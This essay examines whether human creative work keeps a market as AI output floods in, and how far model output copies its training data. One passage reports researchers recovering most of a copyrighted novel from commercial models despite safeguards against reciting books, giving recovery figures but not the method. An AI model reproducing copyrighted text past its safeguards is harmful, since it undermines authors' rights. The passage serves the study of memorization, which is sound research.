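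OnlyFans also shows how unevenly a human premium can be distributed. The average creator earned about $1,250 last year, and half are thought to make less than $180, according to IBTimes UK's *Erika Eleniak's OnlyFans Success Is Rare* (2026). The top 1 per cent take about a third of the payouts. Some of them were famous before they joined, although Joralemon also mentions Sophie Rain, a former waitress who reportedly earned about $43 million in her first year. Abandoned accounts probably lower the average, but it still gives little reason to expect that most artists could make a living by selling access to themselves.

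Joralemon expects human authorship to become the scarce good in journalism and podcasting too, as AI text and voices multiply. This seems plausible for podcasting, since many listeners follow a host from week to week and feel they know them. A newspaper's name can also reassure readers that somebody checked the facts, which is a reason to pay that has little to do with intimacy.

This argument is harder to apply to novels. A few novelists sell something like access, through newsletters, festivals and signed copies, but most readers never meet or write to the author of a book they love. Elena Ferrante has sold millions of novels under a pseudonym without ever appearing in public. Her readers may care a great deal that a person wrote the books, but they buy them without any contact with her. So a premium for human novels would have to rest on what readers believe about the author's mind and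 experience, and OnlyFans is very weak evidence of how much they would pay for that.

Background music is an even harder case for this argument. The customers who ignored the AI singer in Horder's café wouldn't have paid more for a human one, so their θ in the pricing model is close to zero. The café owner, who chooses the music, may care only that it's cheap and inoffensive.

### The handicraft objection

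Handmade goods have already faced competition from machines. Hand-woven cloth still sells at a premium, and by law Harris Tweed must be woven by hand at the weavers' homes in the Outer Hebrides. But that premium did not save the hand-weaving trade. Economic historians estimate that Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1820 and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s, while the country's cotton industry grew enormously.

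Imas replies that most people in the nineteenth century were too poor to buy handwoven cloth, so they bought machine-made shirts, which met the basic need for much less money. He expects spending to shift back towards human makers once people have all the cheap goods they want. As evidence, he notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio is much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

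In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Philip Trammell doubts that people will ever have all the cheap goods they want, because inventors keep adding new ones. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People became vastly richer, but they bought new goods such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 per cent of the US economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably always spent a larger share of their income on human performers than the poor have, so their habits don't reliably predict what everyone will do when average incomes reach that level.

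This is a good objection to a forecast about the whole economy. Live experiences have taken a growing share of spending, but that share started so small that both economists can accept the figure. Trammell also grants that people may keep preferring human players in chess and football, whatever machines can do. He doubts that a few such cases will keep labour's share of all income high.

A small share of a growing market may be enough for artists. Trammell's example is original Coca-Cola, which fell from over 50 per cent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent today as rivals brought out new drinks. Americans now buy so much more soda that the company almost certainly sells more original Coke than it did in 1940. The handloom weavers also had a falling share of a growing market, but most of them lost their living. Customers asked for Coke by name, and only one company could supply it,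 whereas few buyers of plain cotton cloth knew or cared who wove it.

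## The case that cheap abundance takes most of the market

Much creative work is closer to plain cotton cloth than to Coca-Cola, because its buyers only need it to serve a purpose and rarely ask who made it. An estate agent needs a picture for a leaflet, and a dentist needs music for the waiting room. Often the person who chooses the work isn't the one who looks at it or listens to it, as in Horder's café, so a customer who cares about human music has no say. If a generated picture is good enough and costs a few cents, an illustrator has to offer something better that the estate agent would notice, which may not be possible for a leaflet.

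People who expect AI to take most of the market start from such purchases. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) describe two possible futures for fiction. AI might displace human writers by offering stories that seem as good for much less money, or the market might split between readers who care only about price and readers who also care how a story was written. The pessimists expect the first group to be much larger, and they add that even buyers who prefer human work have limited time for it.

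Nobody has a reliable figure for how much creative work people buy purely for use, and the category is narrower than it looks. Light reading is a doubtful example, because thriller and romance readers often follow one author through twenty books. Background music fits better, since many listeners don't know what is on their own playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covers 9,000 people in eight countries, surveyed for the French streaming service Deezer. Of those who used streaming services, 74 per cent thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined it in October and found at least one such track in 57 per cent of the libraries. If the two groups were alike, at least 31 per cent of listeners would have had AI music without realizing it, though for some that could mean one track in a library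 of hundreds. In the same survey, 69 per cent said fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, but only 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter it out.

### Rabbits and lettuce

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes attention as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) quotes Simon's essay at length. Simon also pointed out that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, and told his friends to count their reading time in the cost of a newspaper. A generated song may cost almost nothing to make, but it takes as much of a listener's time as any other song of the same length.

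Suppose that an audience has 1,000 hours to spend and that 100 human works share them equally, so each gets 10 hours. Then AI works arrive, each of which draws a tenth as much attention as a human one. Ten AI works together count for as much as one human work, so:

hours per human work = 1,000 ÷ (100 + 0.1 × number of AI works)

| AI works | Hours per human work | Hours per AI work | Human share of all attention |
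|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 100% |
| 900 | 5.3 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 9,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

In this example, human works lose 90 per cent of their audience because there are so many AI works, even though each human work is still ten times as attractive as each AI work.

The industry's own forecast is less drastic. A study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' rights societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimates that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028 (cited in Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). That is far less than most of the market, even though rights societies have an interest in a large number.

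### Who does the ranking

People search, follow recommendations and look at the first few results, whereas the example assumes that they spread their attention over everything available. Simon thought that an information system reduces the load on people only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks", and a good ranking program does this by going through thousands of songs and suggesting ten.

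Ranking by appeal gives human works only limited protection, because appealing AI works still accumulate as the supply grows. Suppose a service shows only works at least as appealing as the human ones. If every AI work falls short, none appears, and each human work keeps its 10 hours. But if one AI work in a hundred is appealing enough, 9,000 AI works add 90 to the 100 human ones, and each of the 190 gets 5.3 hours. With 90,000 AI works, the service shows 1,000 works, and each gets one hour.

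Filtering by origin has a much stronger effect, if the service can tell which works are AI-made. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations, and in October 2026 it promised users a switch that would also hide them from search results. In August, Spotify began labelling the profiles of fully AI-generated artists and said it would stop recommending their music, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify removed more than 50 million AI "slop" and spam tracks from its recommendations in the year to October.

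Deezer's figures suggest that a large volume of AI uploads need not attract much listening. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Wendel adds that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half of one per cent of all streams. But streams include decades of older music, so the share of uploads and the share of streams aren't directly comparable. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures can't show what listeners would play if it recommended them.

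A few companies make these decisions and can reverse them. A streaming service that divides a fixed pool of royalties among tracks pays out the same total whoever made the music. But if it owned generated tracks, or licensed them at a lower rate, it would save money every time it played one in place of a human song. Deezer now benefits from filtering, partly because it sells its detection software to other companies. Abel and Johnson note that book editors and retailers could also limit how much AI fiction reaches readers.

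### A contest between people and models

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, study this competition with a Tullock contest, a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each contestant's share of the prize is their own output divided by everyone's output. Here the prize is attention, and output combines quantity with quality. Their addition is an AI contestant that learns from the human ones:

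AI output = α × (total human output)^β

The number α measures how efficiently the AI uses its training data. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the AI's output grows as people produce more.

In the first version of the model, AI is a separate rival. Yao and colleagues prove that if AI output responds to human work at least as strongly as audience size does, the contest has exactly one equilibrium, where no creator would gain by changing only their own output. They also find that in a large market AI can reduce the total amount of human work only by a limited factor, which they call "symbiosis", though they add that some individual creators may do much worse. AI can't drive everyone out of the model's market, largely because the formula sets AI output to zero if people stop creating.

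Human creators can still do very badly under this kind of coexistence. If the audience is fixed, β is 1 and α is 9, the AI produces nine units for every human one and takes 90 per cent of the attention, leaving people to compete for a tenth of what they used to share. If the creators are identical and their costs rise in proportion to output, the result is a stable outcome in which each produces and earns a tenth as much as before.

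The assumption that AI depends on what people produce now is also doubtful. If songwriters stopped work, an AI system trained on a century of songs would still have what it learned from them, although it would slowly go out of date. Yao and colleagues say their model fits people who post often and with little effort on sites such as TikTok and YouTube, and may fit the arts less well.

In the second version, any creator can switch to AI freely. When a creator's work on one topic doesn't affect the cost of working on another, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch and the most efficient keep working by hand. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly everyone switches. In simulations, total human earnings fell as AI improved. The average earnings of the remaining human creators rose, but that average excludes those who had switched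 to AI.

When work on different topics does share costs, the competition may never reach a stable outcome. In one example, creator A switches to AI, and creator B responds by producing less. A's AI then gets worse because it has less to learn from, so A goes back to working by hand. That gives B a reason to try AI, and the cycle starts again. Yao and colleagues also simulated creators who could divide their effort among topics, and found that stronger AI pushed them from popular topics towards niche ones.

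### Why the middle might empty

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) predicts that human work will survive at the top of the market and disappear from the middle. In its model, buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. AI work is very cheap and human work costs much more, but only human work can exceed a certain quality.

In a made-up example, quality runs from 0 to 10, AI can reach 6.5, and a human work costs $12 more to make than an AI one. The buyers who care most about quality will pay $6 for each extra point.

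1. Up to 6.5, AI offers the same quality for $12 less, so nobody pays for human work.
2. A human work that scores 7 is better than anything AI can make, but the extra half-point is worth only $3 to the keenest buyers, and the maker loses money.
3. The extra quality covers the extra cost only when the human work is at least two points better, which means a score of 8.5 or more.

So human works between 6.5 and 8.5 disappear, although they are better than the AI works that remain. This prediction depends heavily on the cap on AI quality. If AI could reach 8.1, even a perfect human work would no longer cover its costs. Human origin could offset this, since a buyer who would pay $6 extra for it, as some do in the pricing model, needs the human work to be only one point better than the AI work.

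Zhang and Zhang cap AI's quality at 65 per cent of human quality and set its cost at 5 per cent of human cost, based on their view of the technology in late 2025. In their simulated market, the share of consumers who buy human work falls only from 14.4 to 12.8 per cent, but its price also falls, from 2.32 to 2.00. Multiplying share by price gives a revenue loss of about 23 per cent for human makers.

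A second simulation follows 50 human creators over 200 periods. Nearly all of them leave the market between periods 40 and 60, because their income falls faster than they can learn new skills. The number later recovers to nine, who have moved from technical skill towards creative skill. Zhang and Zhang used a search program to find settings in which some human creators survived, and penalized settings that led to early extinction, so the result isn't evidence that some will survive. They also assumed that AI's creative skill would improve much more slowly than its technical skill.

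Their model also includes Simon's point that information burdens the people who receive it. Each new AI work makes searching slightly harder for every buyer, including those who want only human work. More AI work always leaves society better off if this clutter bothers people very little, but if it bothers them a lot, the gains from low prices eventually give way to losses. They suggest a tax on the volume of AI output, or a reliable label for human work that would let buyers skip the rest.

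### Stars and unknowns

A large increase in new work doesn't affect all human creators equally. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. Hearing ten mediocre singers doesn't replace hearing one great one, and a recording lets one singer reach millions of people at little extra cost. If everyone can hear the best soprano for the same price as the second best, most will choose the best, so a small difference in talent becomes a huge difference in income.

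Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, argues against Rosen that stars need not be more talented than other artists. In his theory, people enjoy music more when they know something about it and can discuss it with friends, so they tend to choose artists who are already popular. Two equally good singers could have very different careers because one had a lucky start.

Either theory suggests that known names will cope better with abundance. Suppose one of the 100 human works in the earlier example is by a star whose fans go straight to it and give it 200 hours. The other 99 share the remaining 800 hours, about 8.1 each. After 9,000 AI works arrive, the star's work still gets 200 hours, but each of the others gets only 0.8. The star's work used to get about 25 times as many hours as each of the others, and now it gets 250 times as many.

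The advantage of a known name might also grow, because it saves searching. If one unknown song in ten is worth hearing, a listener who gives each song thirty seconds will find a good one after about five minutes on average. If AI songs lower that share to one in a hundred, the search will take fifty minutes on average, and many people will play someone they already like instead. A good recommendation program would shorten the search and reduce this advantage.

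Rosen's mechanism doesn't favour people as such. If listeners cared only about the sound and the best song were AI-generated, most of the audience would choose it. Adler's theory gives human stars more protection because fans have more to learn and discuss about a real person, though fans of an invented singer can also find some things to learn and discuss.

### How newcomers get started

Many artists first became known through routine commissions. Andy Warhol, for example, drew shoes for newspaper advertisements in the 1950s. AI can most easily replace commissions like these, because the buyer only wants an adequate picture.

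*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) explains why this could harm buyers as well as artists. In its model, a newcomer's talent is revealed only on the job, and then every employer knows it. Newcomers can't pay for their own trial, and they can't promise to keep working cheaply if they turn out to be good. An employer who tries one bears the whole cost if they fail, but competitors can bid for them if they succeed. So employers try too few newcomers and overpay workers known to be mediocre.

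Suppose a magazine pays any artist $300 for a small drawing. Before AI, it had to hire someone, so trying an unknown artist cost no more than hiring an established one. If a $1 generated drawing will do, trying the newcomer costs an extra $299. And if she proves brilliant, other magazines can hire her without having paid for the trial.

*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) tested the theory with four decades of data on football managers, whose results are easy to measure. More than a fifth of the experienced managers whom clubs hired had less ability than the average recent novice. Replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations. But football clubs have to hire someone, while a magazine that can use AI for small drawings may stop trying newcomers altogether.

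The way platforms pay creators also affects who can enter the market. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) analyzes a platform that ranks works by quality and divides a fixed pool of money according to rank. When rewards are small compared with the cost of excellent work, creators already on the platform compete until they expect no profit, and a newcomer with the same costs would expect a loss. This result doesn't cover an AI user with much lower costs, who might still get in.

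Under the second rule, the platform pays in proportion to quality, and whether a creator joins depends on how cheaply she can make something slightly good. If the pool is $1,000 and the works on the platform have a total quality of 4, a newcomer's first small contribution earns $250 per unit of quality. A creator whose costs start at $200 per unit will join. If AI works raise the total to 10, the rate drops to $100 and she stays out. An AI user whose costs start at $5 per unit joins in either case. Zhu and colleagues show that a platform could improve quality by charging an entry fee and adding it to the pool, but the fee would be hardest on beginners with no money.

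Artists can also start without commissions. Philip Glass was still driving a taxi in New York at about forty, and most first novels are written before anybody pays for them. The loss of small jobs probably matters more to illustrators and advertising composers than to novelists. Beginners can also post their work online for free, though it has to compete for attention with everything else there.

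### Cheaper tools and new audiences

The AI tools that flood the market also make it cheaper for people to produce their own work. A songwriter who used to hire a band for a demo can now generate the backing and sing over it, which weakens Terviö's assumption that newcomers can't pay for their own trial.

Whether AI tools can save enough money to keep human creators in profit depends on how far attention falls. Suppose each hour of attention earns $10 and a human work costs $60 to make. With 10 hours of attention, the work earns $100, a profit of $40. With 5.3 hours, it earns $53 and loses $7. If AI tools cut the cost to $20, those 5.3 hours bring a profit of $33, but a work that gets only one hour still loses $10. Competitors have the same tools, and lower costs bring in more of them, which leaves less attention for each work. A songwriter who relies heavily on AI may also lose some of the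 premium buyers pay for human work.

A better reply to the pessimists is that some of the new works reach people who weren't buying anything before. In Zhang and Zhang's simulation, the share of consumers who buy some creative work rises from 14.4 to 48.2 per cent. Even if every customer lost by human makers switches to AI, more than 95 per cent of AI's customers are people who had bought nothing. This result follows from the model's assumption that many people want creative work but can't afford it. That assumption is less plausible for recorded music, which is already free with advertisements, than for things nobody could afford to commission, such as the song for the taxi passenger in Rome or a bedtime story about a child's own dog.

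Attention isn't completely fixed either. People can take time from housework or television, and Yao and colleagues allow for an audience that grows as more work appears. In the example with 9,000 AI works, those works receive 900 hours. If nobody would otherwise have spent 600 of those hours on creative work, human works lose only 300 hours and get 7 each instead of 1. It is hard to know which hours are new, though, because a child who hears a generated story about her own dog might otherwise have heard one from a book.

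## How far model output goes beyond its training data

To find out how original generated work is, researchers compare a model's output with the works it was trained on. The work's effect on the market isn't evidence of originality, because generated work can take customers from human work whether or not it is new. The most complete explanation so far of how output comes to differ from the training data covers small image models.

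### What a perfect image model would do

An image model that removed noise perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, so new pictures depend on a model's errors. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) ask why those errors produce sensible pictures rather than garbage.

In training, the program fades each picture and adds noise. Let a be a number that falls from 1, for a clean picture, to 0, for pure noise. At each stage the program multiplies every pixel value by √a and adds noise with a variance of 1 − a. To make a picture, the model runs this process backwards. At every step it has to estimate the score, which is the direction of change that would make the noisy picture more probable. For a finite set of training pictures, the ideal score has an exact formula. If x is the noisy picture and y₁, y₂ and so on are the training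 pictures, then:

ideal score = sum over all i of wᵢ × (√a × yᵢ − x) ÷ (1 − a)

The expression in the first brackets points from x towards a faded copy of one training picture, so every training picture pulls x towards itself. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x was picture yᵢ before the program added noise. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to:

exp(−dᵢ² ÷ (2 × (1 − a)))

Here dᵢ is the distance between x and the faded copy of yᵢ, so the nearest training pictures pull hardest.

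Suppose there are two training pictures, and the squared distances from x to their faded copies are 4 and 6. When 1 − a is 0.5, the nearer picture has 88 per cent of the weight. When 1 − a has fallen to 0.1, the same distances give it 99.995 per cent. In practice the distances also change, because the pull brings x closer to the nearer picture. This raises that picture's weight and strengthens the pull, until x is a copy of the picture.

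### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli identified two features of convolutional networks, a common design for image models, that prevent them from calculating this ideal score. One is locality, meaning the network decides how to change a pixel by looking only at a window around it. The other is equivariance, meaning the network applies the same rule at every position. If the whole picture moves three pixels to the left, so does the output, and the network has no direct information about where a window lies in the picture.

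Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best score a model could calculate under each restriction. A model with equivariance alone could produce only its training pictures, shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, the model guesses separately for each window which training picture it came from, so opposite corners can move towards different pictures, but every patch has to stay where it was in the original. With both restrictions, a patch from anywhere in any training picture can end up anywhere in the new one. They prove that if this process settles, every pixel takes its colour from the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

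A toy case shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. Two training pictures, one all black and one all white, are each divided into four patches. If each patch of a new picture can follow either original, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, of which two are the originals and 14 are new. With 64 patches there would be about 18 billion billion combinations. Real windows overlap, which rules out many of these combinations. In Kamb and Ganguli's black-and-white example, with windows of three pixels by three, every pixel has to match the majority colour in its window.

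To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used four collections of tiny images, showing handwritten digits, clothes, celebrity faces, and animals and vehicles. For the best-predicted network on each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match, and for other pairings of network and collection it was as low as 0.89. The theory isn't wholly independent of the networks, because they had to measure how large a window the networks used at each stage. But it reproduced the networks' mistakes as well as their successes, including trousers with three legs. The windows shrink as the picture forms, to less than about five pixels across near the end, so a network can start adding a leg in one part of the picture without information about how many legs the trousers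 already have.

The fit is looser for networks that use attention, as many image generators now do. Attention lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. On 100 pictures from one such network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that copies training pictures. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to carve a coherent object out of the mosaic and smooth the background behind it. Kamb and Ganguli don't have a full theory of how it does so.

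Later work does not supply one either. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) restates the patch mechanism and looks for a simpler description that depends less on the details of the training pictures. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models that work with separate symbols, such as text tokens, but leaves attention-based models to future work. It also cites a rival account that traces locality to the pictures instead of the network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be related, so a network might learn to rely on nearby pixels whatever its design. If that is right, it could help explain why the theory partly works for networks with attention.

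The artists who sued Stability AI called its image generator a collage tool, and for small convolutional networks the mosaic theory partly supports them. Every pixel in the images the theory's formula produces comes from a training image. But a collage normally contains recognizable pieces of other works, while a patch five pixels wide may show only the edge of a sleeve. The formula also requires access to all the training patches, whereas a trained network has learned to produce nearly the same result without storing them.

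### When copying begins

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think researchers have largely settled why big image models don't simply copy their training images. Their explanation, which has little to do with patches, is that developers stop training long before the model has time to memorize the images.

In one study, researchers trained networks on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs and recorded when copying began. The number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of photographs. If that relation held at any scale, a collection of five billion pictures would take about 300,000 times as many steps as their largest one. However, bigger networks began copying sooner, and the researchers warn that their findings may not all carry over to larger models.

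These results limit what the patch theory can explain. Longer training led to copying in these experiments, so a network's design isn't enough to prevent it. Marion and Wu used only one type of network, so they couldn't test whether the pictures it made before it began copying were patch mosaics. Both explanations may well be right. A network's design could shape what it produces early in training, and ending training soon enough could keep it from copying.

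Marion and Wu also separate novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, which is how well the output matches the kind of picture the model was meant to learn. Pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and a copied photograph is the reverse. The usual quality scores compare a batch of generated pictures with real ones. In Marion and Wu's runs, these scores were nearly the same whether the real pictures came from the training set or were photographs the network had never seen, even as the network went from producing new pictures to copying. A developer who watched only those scores could therefore miss the change.

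In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) study how the change from generalizing to copying depends on model size. They compare the training error of a model that has learned the general pattern with the error of a model that has stored as many examples as it can hold. On artificial data, trained models switched to copying at close to the size where storing examples gave the lower error.

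Large generators occasionally copy their training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from the caption of each, and found about a hundred near-copies. Repetition in the data makes copying more likely, so removing duplicates is an obvious precaution.

That may not be enough, according to *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings of symbols from an artificial grammar that allows about 6.4 billion. Because they knew every valid string, they could distinguish copies from new valid strings. The models first copied strings made of common parts, even when no string appeared twice in the data. Some earlier studies of text had instead found unusual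 passages over-represented among the memorized ones, as one might expect, since unusual examples are the hardest to predict from a general rule. The researchers confirmed their result in image models, so a model would probably copy an ordinary beach sunset before a very strange painting if each appeared once in its training data.

Before the models copied whole strings, they overused common pieces of them. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measure this with a number λ:

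λ = (observed share − fair share) ÷ (1 − fair share)

The observed share is the proportion of generated pieces that also appear in the training data. The fair share is the proportion expected from a model that followed the grammar without favouring any piece. If the fair share is 40 per cent and the observed share is 55 per cent, λ is (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.25. The model behaves as though it copied a quarter of its pieces and generated the rest by following the grammar.

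Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that "slop", meaning bland output full of stock features, comes from stopping a model's training at the wrong moment. A perfectly trained language model could produce more than what is typical, contrary to what some critics say, because it would end "The cat sat on the" with "mat" only as often as people do. If developers stopped its training at the wrong moment, it might use that common ending too often. However, the researchers studied diffusion models, not models that predict the next word. In their experiments, more varied training data delayed copying.

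### Books inside language models

Language models can store much longer pieces of their training data, sometimes entire novels. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They went through each book in overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 separate ones:

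p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance, its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be only about 0.5 per cent. The study counted a passage as memorized if the model's chance of reproducing it was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. A model rarely reaches that average on text it hasn't seen.

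They checked this by running the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold; the closest had a chance of about one in ten quadrillion.

Most models had memorized very little of most books, with some extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of the passages in a large collection of books, but essentially all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Given just the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could produce the whole novel almost word for word. The table compares that novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books.

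| Model | Book | Share of the book recoverable at 1% probability or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data, so including a book doesn't guarantee that a model will memorize it. Fame seems to matter, probably because people quote famous books all over the internet, but so do the developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 per cent. The test can also miss memorized text when the prompt is short.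 Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, but nearly 80 per cent when given 800.

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering long stretches of books from four of them in 2025. The best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered 95.8 per cent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The researchers also recovered nearly all of three other books from Claude, one still in copyright and two out of copyright. But they mainly tried books that Llama was already known to have memorized, and most of their attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. The four *Harry Potter* runs used different settings, so the results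 can't be used to rank the models. All four models are now well out of date, and these results don't show how much text could be extracted from their successors.

A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that commercial models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 per cent of a copyrighted book after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. It counts any run of five consecutive words that appears in both the output and the book. Researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a good writer will produce short phrases like "two cups on the table" by chance. The measure also pools matches from a hundred attempts at every excerpt. Each prompt contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, so the model could sometimes rebuild a phrase from the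 names and events in the summary.

Cooper points to 24 results in which the paper reported that a model had memorized between 20 and 51 per cent of a book, although no single attempt had matched more than 20 words in a row of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. The paper also didn't apply the same measure to books the model can't have seen, which would be the most useful check. Cooper helped to write both extraction studies above and so has a stake in how others measure memorization, but readers don't have to trust Cooper to accept this criticism. Some of the paper's other matches ran to hundreds of words, and Cooper accepts those as real.

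### New wording and new meaning

Text that a model hasn't copied may still not be original in any interesting sense. The simplest way to measure novelty is to look for runs of words that appear very rarely or never in the training data. Researchers call a run of n words an n-gram and the measure n-gram novelty. A program can apply the measure to trillions of words, but nonsense gets the highest possible score.

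Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether phrases that are absent from a model's training data are also the ones writers judge creative. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two open models write passages with the same content. They chose models with public training data so that they could check every phrase against it. 26 professional writers read the passages closely and rated selected expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context.

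This produced 8,618 ratings, and the writers called an expression novel in only 7 per cent of them. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, about 9 per cent of ratings were "creative", which is slightly above that average. Unusual wording is therefore a real but weak sign of creativity. Some of the expressions the writers admired used very ordinary words, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", from one of the human stories.

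In the same study, unusual wording in the human passages was no less likely to fit its context than ordinary wording. In the open models' passages it was less likely to fit, especially in those from the larger and newer of the two models. A smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found similar failures, including morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for those two models as for the human authors. But that comparison used only five passages from each model, and *New Yorker* fiction is a demanding standard.

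Counting word runs can also overstate novelty, because a paraphrase may share no long run of words with its source. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They turn each passage into a vector and look for the training passage whose vector points in the most similar direction:

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any training passage

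Even new human writing repeats familiar ideas, so one measure of novelty divides a model's similarity to its training data by the typical similarity of human texts that weren't in that data. If the model's passages score 0.72 and the human texts score 0.60, the result is 1.2, so the model stays closer to the training data than people do. A result of 1 means the model's writing is about as novel as human writing.

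The test covered SmolLM and SmolLM2, two model families with public training data. When SmolLM continued a text that a person had begun, its novelty score was about 1, and SmolLM2's was slightly lower. Both stayed closer to their training data when they wrote without any context, so some of the novelty came from the human opening. The human texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers, an easier standard than literary fiction. The models are also tiny compared with current ones, and a rambling passage can score well because nobody has written anything like it.

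Training the models to follow instructions raised their novelty scores. This finding and the studies that attribute the similarity of models' stories to the same stage of training can both be true, because the novelty scores compare output with training data, while those studies compare the stories with each other. A model could move further from its training data and still give every user much the same story.

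*GENIE* compares stories with one another and separately scores features such as plot, setting, characters and style. A program applies the same questions to every story, such as where it takes place, and checks how unusual the answers are. A detective story set on a submarine might score highly for setting and poorly for plot. Rewording a story barely changes its scores. But the comparison set is 3,404 stories by 21 models, so a high score shows only that a story is unusual for AI-generated fiction.

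### Sameness across works

Similarity between a model's outputs is hard to notice from a single work. Someone who asks a model for one story may be delighted with it, but a magazine editor who receives fifty stories from fifty users of that model may find them hard to tell apart.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them see ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, but the stories written with it resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided.

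*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that answers to open-ended requests are similar, both within each model and between models from different companies. It compared the models' answers to requests collected from real users. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, it reported that the answers fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. If so, a poet would gain little variety by switching to another company's model.

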